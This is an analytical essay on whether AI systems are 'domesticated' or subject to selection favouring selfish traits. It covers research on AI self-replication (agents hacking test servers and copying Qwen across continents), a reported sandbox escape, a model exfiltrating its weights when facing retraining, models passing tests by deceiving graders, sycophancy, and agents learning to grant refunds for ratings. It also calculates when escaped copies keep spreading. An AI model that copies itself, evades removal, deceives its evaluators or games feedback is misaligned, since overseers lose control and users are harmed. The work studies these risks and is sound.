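Under blind selection, an animal that protects itself and gathers resources will almost always leave more descendants. Social insects that die defending the nest are an exception, but one biologists can explain. Dog breeders have reversed this pressure by breeding many dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding. Dogs vary in temperament, pass it on and differ in how many puppies they leave, so they meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet the result is the opposite of selfishness.

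The charge succeeds against the general premise that selection breeds selfishness. It is weaker against Hendrycks's claims about markets, such as that a company gains when its agents are willing to break the law. Those claims are about which traits people will reward, and breeders can reward the wrong ones. Boudry and Friederich answer them separately, by pointing out that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition.

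Boudry and Friederich also warn against reading too much into the evolutionary sense of "selfish". A cocker spaniel's genes for floppy ears spread because people like floppy ears. Saying that the genes manipulate people into copying them is not strictly wrong, but the explanation doesn't need it. An obedient AI assistant that displaces its rivals would be selfish in the same harmless way. They worry about an individual system that has its own survival among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want.

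Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems were domesticated when Boudry and Friederich were writing, because people decided which systems to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself.

An animal or an AI system can pass the test and still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Those systems would be fully domesticated, because people would control all their reproduction. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that AI will have the traits its breeders select for. How reassuring that is depends on what the breeders want and how well they can judge what they are getting.

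### From useful to sycophantic

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel is more specific about what breeders want. He starts from the fact that a living thing must constantly maintain itself or die. Natural selection has therefore given animals internal signals, such as pain and taste, that steer them away from danger before it kills them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Competition for food and mates has also given many animals a drive to dominate their rivals.

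AI systems have no such history. In Heylighen's account, people select technologies for usefulness, and training speeds up this selection. When developers train a model on human ratings of its answers, the kinds of answer people like become more common. He expects this to produce a submissive or "sycophantic" system that flatters its users and agrees with them, and has no drive to control them.

Heylighen cites reports of people who became paranoid or psychotic, or killed themselves, after sycophantic chatbots encouraged their delusions. He treats sycophancy as a separate problem from dominance, but it is also a problem for the argument from breeding. Few developers or users would knowingly choose an assistant that worsens a delusion. They may still select one, because a pleasing answer is easier to recognise and reward than a helpful one. If flattery harms users but helps a model spread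 by keeping them using it, the model is selfish in the evolutionary sense, even if it is also submissive.

### One breeder or thousands

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry criticised the comparison with domestication in their April 2026 paper. Boudry quotes their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and answers them one by one. He later condensed the essay into a letter to the journal that published their paper, and they replied in July.

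One objection is that domestication implies central control, which AI often lacks. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone with suitable computers can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues say that when hobbyists, companies and competitors all decide which versions survive, the result looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that farming was never centralised either. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs, often without any plan, and they produced many kinds of dog because they wanted different things. He expects varied demand to make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type.

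This answers the claim that selection by many people amounts to blind selection. But the makeup of a population depends on how fast each version spreads as well as on how many people prefer it. Suppose 99 people each keep one copy of a docile agent, and one person starts with a single copy of another agent, whose copies triple every month. After five months there are 243 copies of that agent and 99 of the docile one. A dog breeder can't multiply dogs this fast, because dogs have small litters and need feeding. Software is much cheaper to copy, although each running copy still needs a computer and someone to pay for it.

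The two sides also disagree about how to classify systems that already exist. Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program, is "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. The program picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. This improves both the agents' test scores and their ability to modify themselves. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, one of which is fixing software bugs, and that test scores largely determine which agents produce offspring. He therefore regards the program as a breeder's tool.

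Control of reproduction has two parts, setting the criteria for selection and doing the copying, and a dog breeder does both. People set the criteria in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but a program does the copying. In the market Hendrycks describes, people do the copying but nobody sets the overall criteria.

### Breeding for the wrong traits

Müller and colleagues also object that selection continues after a model leaves the company that made it. The company may select for docility, but a social media platform may favour versions that keep people scrolling, and criminals may favour versions that get past security filters. This later selection could bring back selfish traits that the company had bred out.

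Boudry accepts that this kind of breeding could do harm, but he blames the breeders. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and he sees no need to call cigarettes selfish to explain why they sell. Müller and colleagues ask who controlled whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug effect. For Boudry, cannabis is like the cocker spaniel, because human wishes already explain how it turned out.

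The distinction between bred and wild AI matters for policy because a government can fine or prosecute a company that breeds addictive software. The distinction is less reassuring when the trait is the ability to evade control. If a criminal breeds agents to slip past filters, the agents may keep that ability after the criminal loses track of them. Deliberate breeding could therefore supply some of the traits that blind selection would later favour.

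### What chess computers show

Boudry uses chess computers to dispute Müller and colleagues' warning that selecting for intelligence will weaken people's control. Programmers have selected these computers for playing strength for decades. The computers now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. Boudry concludes that a desire for dominance does not come automatically with intelligence, and that someone would have to program it in or it would have to arise through thousands of generations of blind selection.

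Chess computers show that a system can become very capable at a demanding task without acquiring a drive to dominate. In the breeding equation that links intelligence to controllability, they are a case where C, the tendency of the two traits to vary together, is close to zero. But a chess program acts only on a board, and deceiving its programmer would not help it win. An agent that handles email and bank accounts works among people who can interrupt it, and misleading them might sometimes help it finish a task. Chess computers are therefore weak evidence about such agents and about systems with "situational awareness", which can represent what they are, how people trained them and how they affect the world. Boudry and Friederich themselves report a widespread expectation that developers will have strong incentives to build systems with this awareness.

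The reply also depends on rejecting **instrumental convergence**, an argument that doesn't rely on natural selection. The argument is that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently intelligent system would pursue them whatever its goal was. Boudry considers it weak and speculative. Boudry and Friederich set it aside in their joint article, so their case for domestication does not rule out this route to power-seeking AI.

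Heylighen tries to refute it by arguing that a system that put one goal above everything else would have to consider far too many possibilities. He estimates that even a 60-turn chess game, with about 30 possible moves a turn, has roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences. No machine could list every obstacle to a goal in the real world, let alone remove them all. Language models avoid the problem by choosing steps that seem plausible given the human writing they learned from, and he thinks this writing mostly steers them towards acceptable behaviour.

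But a system can do harm without removing every obstacle, since one or two plausible steps may be enough. In Heylighen's own example, an assistant trying to save its user's job might look for compromising information to blackmail the user's boss into dropping the dismissal. He expects safeguards to prevent anything so obvious. Still, the assistant's plan comes entirely from trying to help, without any wish to survive or dominate.

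### Deception with and without a motive

Müller and colleagues' next objection is that AI systems already deceive people, and that some keep hidden triggers, cues that set off behaviour the system does not otherwise show. If so, the people doing the selecting cannot reliably tell which systems are safe. Boudry complains that they give no source for this. He argues instead, following Séb Krier, an AI safety researcher at Google, that language models learn from human writing and so continue a story in whatever way fits it. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might say, just as one placed in a romance will write a declaration of love.

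Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry later argued in *What Does AI Want?* that training produces only the appearance of deception, though he accepts that even the appearance can be worrying. In biology, he writes, a deceiver must have something to gain. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't intend to deceive, but the genes for those markings spread because the markings fool predators. A language model in use gains nothing this way, because fooling a user does not affect whether the model gets copied.

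By this definition, deception requires only a feedback loop in which misleading others leads to more copies, not a mind. Boudry may be right that a single running instance is not part of such a loop, but the weights it runs on could be. Developers compare versions of a model and keep the ones that score well. If some versions score well by misleading the people or programs that grade them, that affects which weights are kept. The engineer Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes in support, says that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems facing pressure to survive. Parameters are weights, so Drexler's point is compatible with this loop.

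Boudry also writes that today's systems want nothing beyond their programming and will wait forever if nobody asks them anything. One reader of the essay responded by citing a July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were working on a task that people had given them, so the incident does not show that they had drives of their own, but it does show that a system's passivity without instructions offers little protection once it has a task.

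### Whether breeders can see what they select

Boudry and Friederich anticipated the objection that a selfish system that understood how people were selecting it might deceive them by behaving well until the selection was over. They reply that this threatens to make the argument circular, since the system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide its selfishness. They add that a Darwinian process would also have to build up selfishness slightly with each generation, over many generations, without developers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no convincing reason to expect this.

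The charge of circularity is too strong. Selection needs variation to act on, and accounts of antibiotic resistance begin with a few resistant bacteria without biologists calling them circular. Training could likewise produce a few models that behave worse when nobody is checking. The demand for a gradual build-up is harder to meet, and a simple calculation with invented figures shows what meeting it would require.

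Suppose developers have 100 variants of a model, and ten of them deceive their testers in ways that later variants can inherit. Tests expose eight of the ten, and the developers discard those. Breeding has cut the deceptive share from 10% to 2 in 92, or about 2%, but the tests cannot catch the two that remain. If deception also improves their scores, so that they leave 1.2 copies for every copy an honest variant leaves, their share will reach about 12% after ten more rounds. If deception brings them no advantage, their share will stay at about 2%, and it may fall to zero if the developers improve their tests in the meantime.

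A similar question arises for the domestication argument, which holds that AI will not become selfish because people will remove selfish systems. This assumes that people can recognise such systems. Researchers can test that assumption, but the argument becomes circular if good behaviour under test is the only evidence that the tests work. Boudry comes close to this when he reports that newer models score better on tests of alignment (how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend) and calls this "domestication working as advertised". Developers would see the same improvement if the models were only getting better at passing the tests.

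Boudry and Friederich discuss how little people understand of AI's inner workings. They point out that breeders knew nothing about DNA for most of history, and that their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous. In his later essay, Boudry concedes that judging AI by its outward behaviour is "not without risk", but notes that dog breeders judged dogs this way for thousands of years.

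The comparison with dogs works only if behaviour in front of the breeder reliably predicts behaviour elsewhere. A bad-tempered dog will usually growl at its owner eventually, and it can't tell which growls will affect whether it is bred. An AI system with situational awareness might be able to tell a test from ordinary use. Evidence that models behave the same way in both would therefore support Boudry's case much more than rising test scores do.

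Breeders can also overlook a visible trait because they are not selecting for it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) charged AI agents for the length of their answers to arithmetic problems. The agents' accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, even though no rule rewarded mistakes.

### How much caution uncertainty justifies

Müller and colleagues base their appeal to precaution on the Rio Declaration of 1992, an international statement on the environment. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They add that they reached conclusions similar to those of Hendrycks, although he worked from AI development and they worked largely from evolutionary biology.

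Boudry objects that people who urge precaution often count the dangers of a new technology but ignore the harm of going without it. He blames opposition to Golden Rice, which was genetically modified to supply vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Denmark and other countries suspended a vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots. He also doubts that expertise in machine learning qualifies anyone to say what it means for a system to have goals, and wants more input from psychologists and biologists. This complaint applies poorly to Müller and Szathmáry, who are biologists.

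Boudry's examples count against taking precautions no matter what must be given up, but the Rio wording asks only for *cost-effective* measures. Müller and colleagues' rule of planning for the worst outcome goes further, and could justify very burdensome restrictions even if only a few experts are pessimistic. Boudry accepts that a risk of truly catastrophic and irreversible harm may call for special caution, so the two sides differ mainly over how likely the harm is and how much is worth giving up to avoid it.

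### Agreement on uncontrolled copying

Both sides agree that AI systems would become dangerous if they copied themselves without human control, passed on their differences and competed over many generations. Boudry and Friederich expect such systems to resist being switched off, as animals resist being killed. They add that selection might not stay blind, because sufficiently intelligent systems could plan their own evolution. Such systems would be neither wild nor under human control, and the record of domestication would be little help in predicting how they would treat people.

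Müller and colleagues warn that attempts to remove self-copying AI could make it harder to remove. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and imperfect controls on AI would likewise leave behind the systems best at evading them. Boudry accepts this and finds it plausible that some AI will eventually escape, by accident or because someone releases it. But he expects a long contest rather than a catastrophe. Security experts have fought computer viruses for decades without a disaster, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

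The history of computer viruses is less reassuring than it looks, because most viruses do not mutate, by Boudry and Friederich's own account. People write the new ones, so defenders have mainly been competing with human programmers rather than an evolving population. Boudry notes that some viruses change their own code, but people designed them to do so.

Despite these differences over severity, Boudry endorses Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. They would also keep all AI reproduction under central human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete".

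## Who controls the copying of AI systems

A rule that kept all AI reproduction under human control could cover three kinds of copying, and different people decide on each. The first is copying a model's weights. The second is launching another instance from weights already on a server. The third is reusing what surrounds a model, such as its prompt, a memory file or a set of tools, with or without the same weights.

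| Kind of copying | Who decides | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or anyone who has the files once the developer publishes them | Deleting every stored copy |
| Instances | Customers, programs that match supply to demand, and agents with permission to launch others | Stopping the program or switching off the computer |
| Prompts, memory files and tools | Whoever writes or shares them, including agents that pass notes to one another | Finding every place where they are stored |

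Rana and Singh make a similar distinction in their proposed risk assessment, which lists the creation of instances separately from the "heritable persistence" of prompts, memories and tools. A thousand instances that run for an hour and leave nothing behind have no descendants. They want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" It can only if its copies keep its traits and make further copies.

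### Where the copying machinery is

A dividing cell copies its DNA with its own enzymes, so a single mutation can be enough to make it divide faster.

A program on the company's servers starts an instance of an AI system when a customer sends a request, and starts more when many requests arrive at once. The instance has no machinery for copying itself, so a change to the weights cannot by itself start another instance. A mutation that makes a cell divide unprompted therefore has no direct counterpart in an AI system that only answers requests.

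An AI system's dependence on outside machinery to copy it protects people only while whoever runs that machinery also decides what gets copied. Viruses depend on the cells they infect to copy them, and the parasites in Ray's Tierra had no copying routine of their own. Both still spread, because their traits caused something else's machinery to copy them. An AI system's traits could have the same effect if they made customers request it more often, or if the system was an agent with permission to launch others.

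### Weights that anyone can download

If a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, nobody else can copy them without stealing them. Many developers publish theirs instead. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its site grew to more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025. It also reports that users increasingly make derivatives, such as fine-tuned versions, as well as downloading models.

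The largest family of derivatives comes from Qwen, a group of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The analyst firm Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that lists 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. People added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, which amounts to at least a quarter of the total. Some derivatives have derivatives of their own. One community account, Unsloth, republishes models in compressed or ready-to-tune form, and many of its versions add to the Qwen family.

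Alibaba's own count is about twice as high. The company claims more than 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026). The two counts may cover different sites or use different definitions, and neither measures how many copies are running. One user may download the same files many times, and a published derivative may never run. Private copies leave no public record, so *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models mainly through Hugging Face's public data, misses them too.

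People chose to make these derivatives, so the process resembles domestication more than going feral. But nobody controls the whole family or can recall it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that a developer cannot repair a flaw in published weights because they are on other people's computers. Users can also cheaply remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. The report puts open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A company that keeps its weights private controls the copying of its own model, but open models with similar abilities may be available within a year.

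### Agents that launch agents

People also share control of copying when they let agents start helpers. The person sets the task and the limits, but the agent decides when to start a helper and what to ask of it. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, an experimental system from 2026 in which an agent can revise its own prompt, memory, skills and helper agents during a single run.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents for uncontrolled self-copying under realistic working pressures. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of the models in that study tried to copy themselves when they had access to software for running programs across a group of computers. The agents' success rate at copying was a poor guide to the risk they posed, because an agent that can copy itself perfectly may rarely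 do so, while a less capable one may try whenever its work piles up.

If each agent, including the helpers, launches an average of 1.5 helpers before it stops, a single agent leads to about 58 agents in the tenth round. This is the closest thing in ordinary AI use to a line of cells multiplying inside a body. But the company still owns the computers, and a cap on spending or on the number of helpers would stop the growth.

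### Tests of self-copying

Several research groups have tested whether an AI system can make a working copy of itself without a person's help. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) instructed 32 systems to do this. Each system had access to its own weights and code, and the researchers gave it the login details for a second, isolated environment. The system had to work out the steps, move its files across, install missing software and start the copy. A trial succeeded only if the copy answered messages and could run without the original.

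Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best each succeeded seven times. One model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded three times. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%.

Pan and colleagues mainly chose models with public weights because, even if an agent built on a closed model copies its program to another computer, the copy must still send every request to the developer's server. If the developer shuts that server down, the original and the copy both stop.

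Müller and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI systems have copied themselves without being told to. The support for that claim comes from a scenario in which systems working on another task came across signs that people intended to shut them down and, in some cases, copied themselves. The 11 successes came from separate trials in which copying was the task, so they do not support the claim.

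The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models on separate steps of self-copying, such as obtaining computing power, obtaining weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 such tests, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tests were simplified, however, and models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies or keeping access to the computers. Completing the whole process is also harder than completing one step, since a system with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts.

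Some tests also count much easier tasks as self-replication. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark covering eight models, reports success in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task. It counts copying a file on the same machine as self-replication, as well as copying to another machine, which it describes as much more complex and more relevant to risk.

In 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research set a harder task. Their agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable test server before installing a copy there.

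| Model | Working copies, excluding refusals | What it copied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 runs (6%) | Qwen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | Qwen |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | Qwen |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | Qwen |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 9 of 47 (19%) | Itself |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 16 of 48 (33%) | Itself |

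The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Including them lowers the larger Qwen model's rate to 7% and the smaller one's to 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 was by far the best at copying, but it and the other Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead.

In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen model spread from its starting machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave one prompt at the start and ended the run after the third copy. At each step the agent also passed the original prompt to the new copy and started it working, so all three kinds of copying happened together. The copies kept copying because each one received the instruction to do so, so no drive to reproduce had to arise in the weights.

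The test was still much easier than spreading outside the laboratory would be. Each target server had a single weakness and none of the usual defences, and needed specialised processors to run the model. The researchers told the agents where these servers were, so the agents didn't have to search for them. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to spreading in real conditions.

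They also distinguish the ability to copy from the tendency to try, and their tests measured only the ability. The tendency can depend on the situation. They cite an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

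### From one copy to a spreading population

A system that can copy itself may still fail to spread. That depends on R, the average number of copies each system makes before someone removes it:

R = copies made per day × days before removal

Suppose each system makes an average of 0.2 copies a day, or one every five days. If people remove each system after four days, it makes 0.8 copies on average, so R is 0.8. Those copies lead to 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or about 5 systems including the first. If removal takes six days, R is 1.2, and each generation is on average 20% larger than the last until suitable machines run short.

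Even then, growth is not certain. The first system might make no copies before someone finds it. If every system lasts exactly six days and makes copies at random moments, the line from a single release dies out about 69% of the time. But if people release ten such systems separately, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 2%.

The number of days in the formula must be the mean, because the median can be misleading. Suppose defenders remove nine copies in ten after 2 days but overlook the tenth for 42 days. The median is 2 days, which would suggest an R of 0.4, but the mean is 6 days, so R is 1.2. A few overlooked machines can keep a population going even if defenders are quick almost everywhere else.

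Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At that rate, a copy removed after 10 days would have made 240 to 480 new copies. This number is R, and it would be that high only if every copy always had another undefended machine available. A more useful calculation splits the copying rate into the number of suitable machines found per day and the share of attempts that succeed. With a 33% success rate and 10 days before removal, R reaches 1 if each copy finds a suitable machine about every three days. If it finds one a month, R is only about 0.11. Real defences would lower the success rate, so a copy would have to find machines faster to reach the same R.

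METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also distinguishes starting a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, from sustaining one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed whether the most capable models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start one. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily and could redact information or withdraw without public notice, so the assessment was less independent than an audit.

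An earlier METR analysis, from 2024, found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. This is compatible with the later finding about what agents could do in early 2026, because the 2024 analysis concerns what future agents might be able to do.

### Tumours that outlive their host

An ordinary tumour multiplies rapidly inside one body but dies with it, so its R between bodies is zero. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes transmissible cancers, which pass from animal to animal, in dogs, Tasmanian devils and marine bivalves (shellfish with hinged shells). Each began in the body cells of one animal and has survived as a lineage, mutating and undergoing selection over many generations. To spread, such a cancer must reach more than one new host, on average, before it dies out in its current one.

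An agent that launches far too many instances of a closed model is like an ordinary tumour, which dies with its host. However large the population grows, it ends when the developer shuts down the servers. Weights running on computers the developer does not control are more like a transmissible cancer, because they can survive that shutdown. The ability to spread to new computers therefore matters more than how fast the instances multiply on the original ones.

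AI weights are harder to eliminate than a cancer in one respect. A transmissible cancer survives only while some of its cells are alive, but a weights file can sit unused on a disk for years until someone runs it again, so removing every running copy doesn't end the lineage. But running the file takes a suitable computer, whose owner may notice the cost. Air and colleagues think few servers reachable over the internet have the necessary processors today, but expect that number to grow as capable models become smaller.

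### How complete control has to be

People can stop a population from growing by keeping R below 1, which does not require the "absolute and complete" control that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research calls for. If each system makes 0.2 copies a day, removing it in just under five days would be enough. Some of the limits Rana and Singh propose could therefore help even if they worked imperfectly. Forbidding agents to obtain cloud computing on their own would reduce the number of copies they could make. Requiring agents to run as signed versions, which an authority could revoke, might shorten the time to removal.

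However, an R just below 1 leaves little margin. One escaped system leads to about 5 in all when R is 0.8, but to 20 when it is 0.95 and to 100 when it is 0.99. New releases also replenish the population. If R is 0.8 and each system is removed after four days, one new release a day would keep about 20 systems running at any time. Even 20 would be too many if a single system could do catastrophic harm.

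An average R below 1 can also hide a minority of systems that keep spreading. Suppose 95 of 100 escaped systems last three days and five last eight. Each makes 0.2 copies a day, and the copies last as long as the original. The overall R is about 0.65, so the population shrinks at first, but R is 1.6 for the five longer-lasting systems, and their descendants can keep multiplying after the others have gone. The centre's argument for perfect control rests on this kind of selection for evading removal. It is a good reason to judge control by the systems that are hardest to remove, though even their R only needs to be below 1, not zero.

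Once weights are published, no one can fully control how they are copied. A rule against all unapproved copying would also apply to the people who publish about 200 Qwen derivatives a day, and it could not be enforced on private copies. A narrower rule could require a person's approval before an agent obtains a new computer or starts a copy of itself on one. Developers could build this requirement into the systems they host, but someone running public weights could ignore it. Stopping such a system would depend on making vulnerable computers harder to find and removing copies quickly.

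## What selection by people and markets favours

Even if people completely control copying, defectors can spread when people reward the traits that make them defectors. Poultry breeders, for example, decide which birds reproduce, yet breeding from the best individual birds can leave the flock no better off.

### Hens chosen singly and by the cage

Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death. A hen that keeps her cage mates away from the food may lay more eggs herself while the cage as a whole lays fewer. She is defecting much as a tumour cell does. A breeder who picks the hens that lay the most eggs will tend to pick hens like her.

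In an experiment published in 1996, William Muir selected hens by group instead of individually. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes how he housed hens that shared a father together in cages of nine, and kept or rejected each family according to how the group did. He aimed to improve both survival and egg numbers. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. By then the selected hens died at about the same rate as unselected hens housed alone, which had no cage mates to hurt them.

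Muir compared his hens with an unselected line, so this result doesn't show what breeding from the best single hens would have done. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* summarises a later experiment on Japanese quail that comes closer to testing that. The experimenters bred two lines for body weight, using the same selection procedure in both. Each cage held 16 birds, which were half-siblings in one line and a random mixture in the other. Over the generations, body weight rose at least ten times as much in the line caged with relatives as in the other line, where the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Deaths from fighting and cannibalism were also lower among the relatives, at 6.6% against 8.5%.

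An example with invented figures shows why the cage mates matter. Suppose a rare gene for bullying makes a hen lay 12 more eggs a year and each of her eight cage mates lay 8 fewer. The cage as a whole produces 52 fewer eggs, so a breeder who compares whole cages will reject the gene, but one who compares single hens from randomly filled cages will favour it because the bully lays 12 more eggs.

If the cage mates are half-sisters, each has a one-in-four chance of carrying the same gene. A bully can then expect to share her cage with two other bullies and lose 16 eggs to them. Her own bullying gains her only 12, so she ends up 4 eggs behind, and even a breeder who judges each hen by her own egg count will reject her. Holding back from bullying therefore meets the kin selection condition, r × b > c, where r is 1/4, the benefit to the others (b) is 64 eggs and the cost to the hen (c) is 12.

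The same pattern appears in other species. Experimenters who selected thale cress for leaf area succeeded when they selected groups of plants, but not when they selected single plants. Selecting flour beetles for population size gave the same result.

*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions that favour group selection. Groups should be small and closely related and rarely exchange members, and a failed group should leave no survivors to breed elsewhere. Most biologists think wild populations seldom meet these conditions, but a poultry breeder can arrange all of them with cages and breeding records.

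A company that runs teams of AI agents can select either individual agents or whole teams. If it keeps the agents that finish the most tasks, it may favour agents that take more than their share of computing time or leave the hard tasks to others. It could remove that advantage by scoring each team's total output and keeping or replacing the whole team, but it would then be harder to tell which agents had helped.

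### A score and what it stands for

People sometimes select for a harmful trait because they want it, as breeders of fighting dogs do, while others bear the harm. A harmful trait can also spread against their wishes if it raises a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. For example, a breeder who wants more eggs from the whole flock, but selects hens by how many eggs each one lays, can end up favouring bullies.

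Heylighen links such failures to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. For example, universities that judge scientists by their number of publications encourage them to publish their work in fragments.

A practical test is whether the people choosing would still keep the trait if they knew how it raised the score. If they would drop it, better measurement may be enough to get rid of it. Otherwise, better measurement won't help, and someone else has to give them a reason to stop. Studies of AI systems have found examples of both, although in most of these studies the harm falls on customers, users or the public rather than on other agents in a group.

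### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether a model that learns from its audience will learn to mislead that audience. They had two small open-weight models, a Qwen model and one of Meta's Llama models, write sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

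El and Zou had a model write competing versions of each text. Twenty simulated people, each played by another language model given a short biography, chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the majority's choices. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments. Either method amounts to one round of breeding, with selection among pieces of text instead of whole models.

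Each trained model then competed against its untrained version, so a model that had learned nothing useful would win 50% of the choices. Another language model checked the texts for problems. In the elections and social media tasks, it counted a text as disinformation if it contained figures that were not in the source. These are the results for the second method:

| Task and model | Choices won | Problem | Before training | After training |
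|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% of texts | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

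The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than this. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales, meaning one trained model won 56.3% of the choices. It presents a 4.9% gain in votes alongside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. It also reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is about 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024 instead of about 23. The change in Qwen's social media posts is much more convincing, since the number with unsupported figures rose from about 17 to 49, although Llama's posts became more accurate.

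El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience whose members were described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The audience again chose the trained models more often, and misrepresentation and populist language rose again. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The link between winning an audience and misleading it therefore depends on the audience as well as the competition.

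Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). They never received the products, so they could not find out that a claim was false. El and Zou note that real users might penalise invented facts, which would weaken the effect.

A company that cares only about sales gets what it wants from a misleading pitch. Its customers would reject the pitch if they knew the truth, but they don't decide how the company trains its model. The sales experiment is therefore mainly evidence about traits that please the people doing the training at others' expense. Laws against deceptive selling and the firms that supply the models can both make such traits less attractive. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model in the same way, OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election task but accepted the other two.

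### Agents that learn from their own records

A similar process can happen inside one agent if it records what got good feedback and uses that record to decide what to do next. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that change through their own activity. Some retrained their weights, while others added to a memory, collected tools or rearranged the steps they followed.

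One simulated customer service agent stored its past actions and customer ratings. Its behaviour was stable for more than 50 rounds. Then the agent granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. By round 60, its behaviour on test requests had become much less safe.

The agent's habit pleased customers and raised its ratings, but it went against the interests and wishes of the business, which presumably wanted high ratings as a sign of good service. The habit did not make the agent spread, because nobody was choosing which agents to copy. A business would be making that choice if it ran several such agents and copied the one with the best ratings.

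Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven leading models as memories. In one, a medical agent had learned to reassure people and suggest deep breathing, and it gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. Averaged over the models, the agents acted against the interests of users or owners in 71.8% of cases, and without the memories they never did. Because the researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcuts tempting, this figure is a poor guide to how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

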